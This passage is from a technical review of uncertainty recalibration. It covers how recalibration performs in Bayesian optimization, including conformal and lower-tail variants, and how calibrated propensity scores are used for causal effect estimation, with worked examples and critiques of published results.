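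Small samples alone can't explain why the two groups got different results. Deshpande and Kuleshov started with only three to five points, where the noise is even greater, and still saw improvements. Recalibration can work with so few points if the model's errors are much larger than the noise, as in the Forrester example, where the model is badly overconfident.

### Why the results differ

The 2024 paper by Deshpande and colleagues does not cite the Danish study, but its online algorithm addresses part of the objection because the algorithm's guarantee doesn't require independent data. However, the 2024 experiments kept the leave-one-out procedure, which the guarantee doesn't cover, so the newer algorithm is unlikely to account for much of the difference.

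The number of starting points is a better explanation, since recalibration's advantage on the Forrester function shrank as that number grew. Deshpande and colleagues also report the area under the curve of the best value found so far, where a smaller area means a faster search. With three starting points, the area was 0.281 with recalibration and 0.345 without. With ten, the number that Foldager and colleagues used, it was 0.0825 with recalibration and 0.0817 without. Both groups therefore found no gain from recalibration on this function after ten random starting points.

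The recalibrators also differed. Foldager and colleagues describe theirs as an isotonic map, a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. It can shift a forecast's mean as well as its width, so it has more ways to fit noise than the 2021 recalibrator, which changes only the standard deviation. Deshpande and colleagues write in their appendix that "more naive applications of calibration fail" and that they designed recalibrators to suit Gaussian forecasts. The difference in recalibrators could explain some of the harm in the Danish results, but neither group compared the two kinds on the same problems.

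The groups also measured calibration at different points. Deshpande and colleagues checked each forecast at the next point the search chose, while Foldager and colleagues used random points from the whole space. A recalibrator trained on the search's own points could improve calibration at the points the search chooses without improving it across the whole space. This may explain why the groups' calibration results differ, but not why their search results do, since both groups judged the search by the values it found.

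The Danish study used far more runs to test the central question of whether recalibration finds better values. But its tuning results come from only six problems, and it did not test very short searches from three to five points, where the case for recalibration is strongest.

### Conformal methods

*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) handles the dependence between points differently. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, even if the model is wrong. To decide whether a value belongs in the set for a new point, the method temporarily adds the point with that value to the data and compares how well the model fits it with how well it fits the real observations. The method excludes the value only if the added point fits worse than nearly all the real observations.

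The guarantee normally requires old and new points to come from the same source. A search violates this requirement because it looks for points better than the ones already found. Stanton and colleagues therefore give more weight to old points that resemble those the search would now be likely to choose. To estimate the weights, they train a classifier to tell existing points from points that the acquisition function favors. Since the acquisition function depends on the weights, they start with equal weights, then update the weights and the acquisition function in turn.

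Where the data give too little support, the set includes every possible outcome, and the method steers the search back towards regions with reliable forecasts. Recalibrating an overconfident model usually moves the search further away from those regions.

On two functions with 20 inputs, the ordinary search's intervals had reasonably good coverage at random held-out points, but their coverage varied widely at the points the search chose. The conformal sets' coverage stayed close to the target at both sets of points. Yet the two searches found about equally good values, so better calibration at the chosen points did not make the search faster. The conformal search did better on two small problems where the noise varied across inputs, beating two methods designed for varying noise even though its own model assumed constant noise. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee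 does not strictly cover data collected by a search.

Deshpande and colleagues compared their 2024 method with Stanton and colleagues' conformal search, using the confidence bound, and report that theirs found better values. Their method also beat one that adjusts the width of the bound during the search on two of three tasks, and the difference on the third was within the margin of error. The comparison with conformal search provides little evidence about which method is better calibrated, and Stanton and colleagues had written that beating ordinary Bayesian optimization was not their main goal.

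In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024), Kim, Zecchin and colleagues criticize both methods for calibrating only on average over the search space, so forecasts can be too wide in one region and too narrow in another. They add that the online method's guarantee assumes noiseless evaluations. Their method handles noise and lets the correction vary by location, and they report that it outperforms the earlier conformal methods when the model is wrong.

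*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) is closer to Kuleshov's original idea. Its method makes the model less confident by giving the data less weight whenever prediction errors exceed the stated uncertainty, and restores the weight as calibration improves. The paper proves a smaller worst-case bound on cumulative regret than for the ordinary model, although this does not guarantee a better search on any particular problem.

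### Calibrating only the low values

When searching for a minimum, accurate probabilities of high values matter little, because expected improvement depends only on the part of each forecast below the best value found so far. Pion and Vazquez (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization*, therefore calibrate only the lower tail. They set the threshold for this tail somewhat above the best value, typically at the level that the lowest 5% of observations fall below, because there are no observations below the best value to calibrate against.

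The forecasts should meet two requirements. If the function is below the threshold on 5% of the search space, the forecasts should give that event an average probability of 5%. Among the points that are actually below the threshold, the forecasts should also get the distribution of values right. The method keeps the Gaussian process's mean and adjusts two numbers, which control the width of the forecasts and the thickness of their tails. It fits these numbers by leave-one-out cross-validation, giving more weight to points in thinly sampled regions because a search concentrates points near promising minima.

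Pion and Vazquez ran 100 searches per function, starting with ten random points per input. They compared their method with an ordinary Gaussian process, the 2024 online method, and a method from their earlier paper, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025), that calibrates the whole forecast. Lower-tail calibration beat the ordinary model on most functions, though the gains were small where the ordinary model already did well. Calibrating the whole forecast brought no consistent improvement. On the four-dimensional Ackley function, their method needed both requirements to beat the ordinary model.

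These gains came despite very small samples. With four inputs, a search starts from 40 points, and only about two of them lie below the threshold. Fitting only two numbers may limit the damage from noise. The tests used exact evaluations and mostly low-dimensional problems, so they don't show whether the method works on noisy problems such as tuning a neural network.

The same experiments are an independent test of the 2024 online method. It performed about as well as the ordinary Gaussian process, except on Ackley. On the ten-dimensional version of Ackley, it did best of all the methods. Deshpande and colleagues also reported gains on Ackley, among other functions.

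On the smoother functions, however, the best results came from the surrogate model in *Relaxed Gaussian process interpolation* (2022), which Vazquez co-wrote. This surrogate does not have to pass exactly through the high observations, so it can fit the low ones better. This changes the predicted values as well as the uncertainty around them, but training takes about ten times as long as with the other methods.

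## Propensity scores: estimating treatment effects from observational data

Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, apply recalibration to the problem of estimating a treatment's effect from records of who happened to receive it. Treated and untreated people are alike on average in a randomized trial, but often not in ordinary medical records, because doctors may give a drug mostly to the sickest patients. Those patients also recover least often, so a helpful drug can look harmful, a distortion called *confounding*.

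Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 58 recover, compared with 72 of the 100 untreated patients. In a plain comparison, the drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 14 percentage points, even though the drug raises the rate by 10 points in both severe and mild cases.

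The *propensity score* is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, which here is 80% for severe cases and 20% for mild ones. *Inverse propensity weighting* gives each person a weight of one over the probability of the treatment that person received. Each of the 20 treated mild cases counts five times, so together they stand in for all 100 mild cases. Write $Q(x)$ for a model's propensity score, $t_i$ for the treatment of person $i$ (1 or 0), and $y_i$ for the outcome. The estimated average treatment effect is

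$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i\,y_i}{Q(x_i)}-\frac{(1-t_i)\,y_i}{1-Q(x_i)}\right)$$

In the hospital, this gives recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, so the difference is 10 points, which is correct. The method requires data on every confounder and *overlap*, meaning that everyone has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

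Weighting is most sensitive to errors in small scores. A treated person with a true score of 0.01 should have a weight of 100. If the model puts the score at 0.001, the weight becomes 1,000, and that person counts ten times as much as they should. A *doubly robust* estimator reduces this risk with a second model, which predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment. The estimator averages the predicted differences and uses the weights only to correct errors in the predictions. With enough data, it is accurate if either model is right.

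### What calibration guarantees

A propensity model is calibrated if, among people given a score of 90%, 90% receive the treatment. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that for any uncalibrated model, the outcome could depend on characteristics and treatment in a way that makes the weighted estimate wrong, however much data one has. They prove a similar result for the doubly robust estimator when the outcome model is wrong for the same people.

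Their example has a single characteristic $X$, which is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if $X=1$ and the person receives the treatment, and 0 otherwise, so the true average effect is 0.5. If people with $X=1$ have a true score of $p_1$ and the model predicts $q_1$, the estimated effect tends to $0.5\,p_1/q_1$. The table applies this formula to true scores of 20% for $X=0$ and 80% for $X=1$.

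| Model's scores for $X=0$ and $X=1$ | Calibrated? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% (the true scores) | Yes | 0.5 |
| 20% and 40% | No | 1.0 |
| 50% and 50% | Yes | 0.8 |
| 40% and 80% | No | 0.5 |

Halving the score for $X=1$ doubles the estimate. The model that gives everyone 50% is calibrated, since half of all people receive the treatment, but its estimate of 0.8 is the same as with no adjustment. The model in the last row is miscalibrated and still gives the right answer, because the people whose score it gets wrong always have an outcome of 0. It would fail for an outcome that is 1 only for untreated people with $X=0$, where it would estimate −0.67 instead of −0.5. Calibration is therefore necessary for a model that must work for every possible outcome, but an uncalibrated model can be more accurate than a calibrated one on a particular outcome.

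Deshpande and Kuleshov acknowledge that calibration alone is not sufficient. They prove that the estimated treatment effect converges to the true effect if the model is also *separable*, meaning that people with different true scores always get different modeled scores. They call this a strong condition, which it is, because a model that is both calibrated and separable must give everyone the true score. They also say that recalibration does not help with confounders missing from the data.

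Another of their theorems shows that calibration can limit extreme weights. A calibrated score is the average of the true scores of the people who share it, so if all true scores lie between 5% and 95%, all calibrated scores do too. An individual's calibrated score can still be lower than their true score, although the paper's appendix says that calibration prevents this. In the table, people with a true score of 80% get a calibrated score of 50%.

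The last claim is that recalibration tightens a bound on the estimate's error as the calibration data grow. The bound is proportional to the average relative error of the scores,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|1-\frac{P(T=t\mid X)}{Q(T=t\mid X)}\right|$$

where $P$ is the true probability of treatment $t$ and $Q$ the model's. One computes this for treatment and for non-treatment and takes the larger figure. Stating 0.001 instead of 0.01 gives a relative error of 9, so the bound penalizes the mistakes that do the most damage.

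However, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true score is 10% for four fifths of the people and 50% for the rest, the outcome is unrelated to this difference, and the model gives everyone 50%. The average relative error is 0.64 for both treatment and non-treatment. Recalibration changes everyone's score to the overall treatment rate of 18%, which changes the errors to 0.71 for treatment and 0.16 for non-treatment. The bound gets looser even though the recalibrated estimate is exactly right with enough data, so the example is more a problem for the bound than for recalibration. The proof wrongly treats the loss inside the bound as a proper scoring rule.

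### The algorithm and its rivals

The method adds one step to ordinary inverse propensity weighting:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a propensity model on the training set.
3. Fit a recalibrator to the model's scores and the actual treatments in the calibration set.
4. Compute the weights from the recalibrated scores.

With cross-validation, every record can be used for both training and calibration. For calibration sets of fewer than about 1,000 people, Deshpande and Kuleshov prefer Platt scaling, which fits a simple logistic curve, to isotonic regression, which overfits more easily.

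Statisticians already had other remedies for bad weights. The simplest is *trimming*, which caps extreme weights or drops the people who have them. In *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) found that misspecified propensity models increase both bias and standard errors, and tested trimming as a remedy. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Ballinari and Bearth, 2024) mentions a rule of thumb that discards everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Trimming makes estimates more stable but can bias them, and the right threshold is hard to know in advance.

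*Covariate balancing* instead chooses weights that make the treated and untreated groups match on selected features, such as average age. Tan (2017), in *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores*, fits the propensity model by solving balancing equations instead of maximizing the likelihood. Tan argues that this controls the relative error of the scores, which also appears in Deshpande and Kuleshov's bound. Deshpande and Kuleshov object that choosing the features to balance takes substantial knowledge of the study, especially when there are many characteristics or they interact. Recalibration works with any propensity model and can be combined with trimming or balancing.

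### The drug simulations

Deshpande and Kuleshov simulated the treatment effects in all their experiments, so they knew the true values. In the main set, a drug cuts the average recovery time to 0.368 of what it would otherwise be. Age, gender and severity of disease affect both the recovery time and the treatment. The propensity model is a logistic regression, which supplies the weights for training a random forest that predicts recovery times. The four simulations differ in the rule for who gets the drug. The table gives the average error in the estimated ratio over ten repetitions.

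| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.498 | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.280 |
| Ordinary propensity scores | 0.348 | 0.211 | 0.164 | 0.075 |
| Trimmed | 0.481 | 0.210 | 0.153 | 0.074 |
| Covariate balancing | 0.509 | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.092 |
| Recalibrated | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.148 | 0.048 |

Recalibration removed more than two thirds of the error in A but less than a tenth in B, where covariate balancing did slightly better. Trimming is a weak baseline here because it was tried at only one threshold, 0.001, which affects few people.

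The design also makes these results hard to interpret. In all four simulations, a person's characteristics fully determine the treatment. In A, for example, people of one gender get the drug if they are older than 45, and people of the other get it if their severity is above 0.3. Every true propensity score is therefore 0 or 1, which violates the paper's assumption of overlap. A perfect propensity model would assign a probability of 1 to the treatment each person received, so every weight would be 1 and the result would be the same as with no weighting, which in A has an error of 0.498. Recalibration must have reduced the error for some reason other than bringing the scores closer to the truth.

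A variant of D avoids this problem by following the rule only 99% of the time. In this variant, recalibration cut the error of logistic regression from 0.031 to 0.016 and also reduced the error of the five other propensity models. The gains were small for the two models best able to represent the rule, a neural network (0.014 to 0.008) and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel (0.012 to 0.009), and neither gain was much larger than one standard error.

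### Images and genes

Deshpande and Kuleshov tested recalibration on high-dimensional data by replacing a yes-or-no characteristic with a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1. The true treatment effect was zero. Recalibration greatly improved a neural network's calibration, but it lowered the error only from 0.107 to 0.095, a difference well within the noise.

Recalibration had little left to gain in this simulation, because the characteristic is only a rough indicator of a hidden confounder that affects both treatment and outcome. The probabilities in the appendix imply that even exact propensity scores based on the characteristic would leave an error of about 0.09. That error comes from unobserved confounding, which recalibration can't remove.

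The largest experiments imitate genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that affect a trait. Ancestry is the confounder, because people with shared ancestors have similar genes and often have similar traits for reasons other than those genes. The method takes each variant in turn as the treatment and uses the others as characteristics. The main comparison has 4,000 simulated people with 100 variants each, and the error is measured over all variants together. The standard tool is the linear mixed model, a regression that accounts for relatedness.

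| Dataset | Ordinary weighting | Recalibrated weighting | Linear mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, 0.1 | 12.56 | 8.13 | 10.24 |
| Spatial, 0.3 | 10.22 | 8.69 | 9.58 |
| Spatial, 0.5 | 9.09 | 8.32 | 8.15 |
| Human Genome Diversity Project | 11.62 | 10.86 | 10.09 |
| 1000 Genomes Project | 11.76 | 9.57 | 9.44 |

Recalibration improved the weighting on all five datasets. The recalibrated weighting did better than the linear mixed model on two datasets and worse on three, though two of those three differences were within the standard errors. Its clearest advantage was on the first dataset, where the ancestry groups are the most sharply separated. The last two datasets use ancestry patterns from real genomes, but their variants and traits are simulated, as in the other three.

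Recalibration made the biggest difference to Naive Bayes, a very simple model that treats all characteristics as independent. When variants are correlated, it counts the same evidence many times and produces extreme scores. With 1,000 variants, its error was 1,456 before recalibration and 18.2 afterwards, compared with 23.6 for recalibrated logistic regression and 19.9 for the linear mixed model. Naive Bayes is also quick to train, and with recalibration it processed 47.6 variants a second, compared with 19.5 for recalibrated logistic regression. Deshpande and Kuleshov base their claim to speed up such studies more than twofold on this comparison, and they give no speed for the linear mixed model.

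### Independent tests

Tests by other researchers suggest that the benefit of recalibration depends on the kind of propensity model. Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni (2022), in *Propensity score models are better when post-calibrated*, started from true propensity scores, distorted them by varying amounts, and then corrected them with Platt scaling. Larger distortions made the estimated effect less accurate, and recalibration removed much of the added error. The test favored recalibration because Platt scaling suits the kind of distortion they used.

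They then fitted several models to five datasets that combined 4,802 real sets of patient characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. Recalibration helped tree-based models substantially and logistic regression much less. Logistic regression minimizes a proper scoring rule during training, so it tends to be fairly well calibrated already if its form suits the data. Recalibration did not consistently make the treated and untreated groups more alike, so the usual check for balance could miss the improvement. The *calibrate* function in the R package WeightIt now offers this correction and cites the 2024 journal version of the study.

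Ballinari and Bearth tested recalibration in double machine learning, a form of doubly robust estimation that uses machine learning for both the propensity and the outcome model. Recalibration reduced the error most when treatment depended strongly on people's characteristics, and neither helped nor hurt when treatment hardly depended on them. They advise choosing the recalibration method with the lowest Brier score, because more accurate propensity scores went with less bias. The Brier score is a better criterion than calibration alone, because even a model that gives everyone 50% can be calibrated.

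They also warn that isotonic regression can output a score of exactly 0, which happens whenever the person with the lowest score in the calibration set is untreated. Deshpande and Kuleshov's theorem on extreme scores doesn't rule this out, because it assumes perfect calibration, which a recalibrator fitted to limited data doesn't achieve.

van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, point to a related problem with the target itself. The usual measures of calibration look at gaps between probabilities. By that standard, stating 0.001 instead of 0.01 is a smaller mistake than stating 0.52 instead of 0.50, yet the first multiplies a weight by ten and the second barely changes it. They therefore calibrate the weights directly, with a loss designed for them. The method sorts people by score, forms groups, and sets each group's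 weight to the number of people in it divided by the number treated.

These weights are one over the scores from ordinary isotonic regression, so part of the method's practical novelty is how it handles groups with no treated people, where the weight would be infinite. It gives these groups the largest finite weight instead. This doesn't affect estimates of outcomes under treatment, which apply that weight only to treated people. In simulations, the method improved doubly robust estimates. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it calibrates the weights without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution, whereas Deshpande and Kuleshov's guarantee for kernel methods requires smoothness.

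Rabenseifner, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* that the split between training and calibration data strongly affects both inverse propensity weighting and double machine learning. They extend existing recalibration methods to make propensity scores more robust in difficult cases, such as small samples or limited overlap.

### Other methods with the same name

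In epidemiology, "propensity score calibration" usually means an older method for handling confounders that the main study did not measure. As *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* explains, this method uses a "gold standard" propensity score from a separate validation study with more detailed data to correct the main study's result. Recalibration in Deshpande and Kuleshov's sense uses no extra information and can't make up for missing confounders. *A cautionary note on using propensity score calibration* reports that the older method is generally biased unless the confounders' effects on the outcome are proportional to their effects on treatment. "Calibrated" can also refer to covariate balancing, as in Tan's title and in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, where "calibrated propensity score weighting" means weights that balance the two groups' characteristics.
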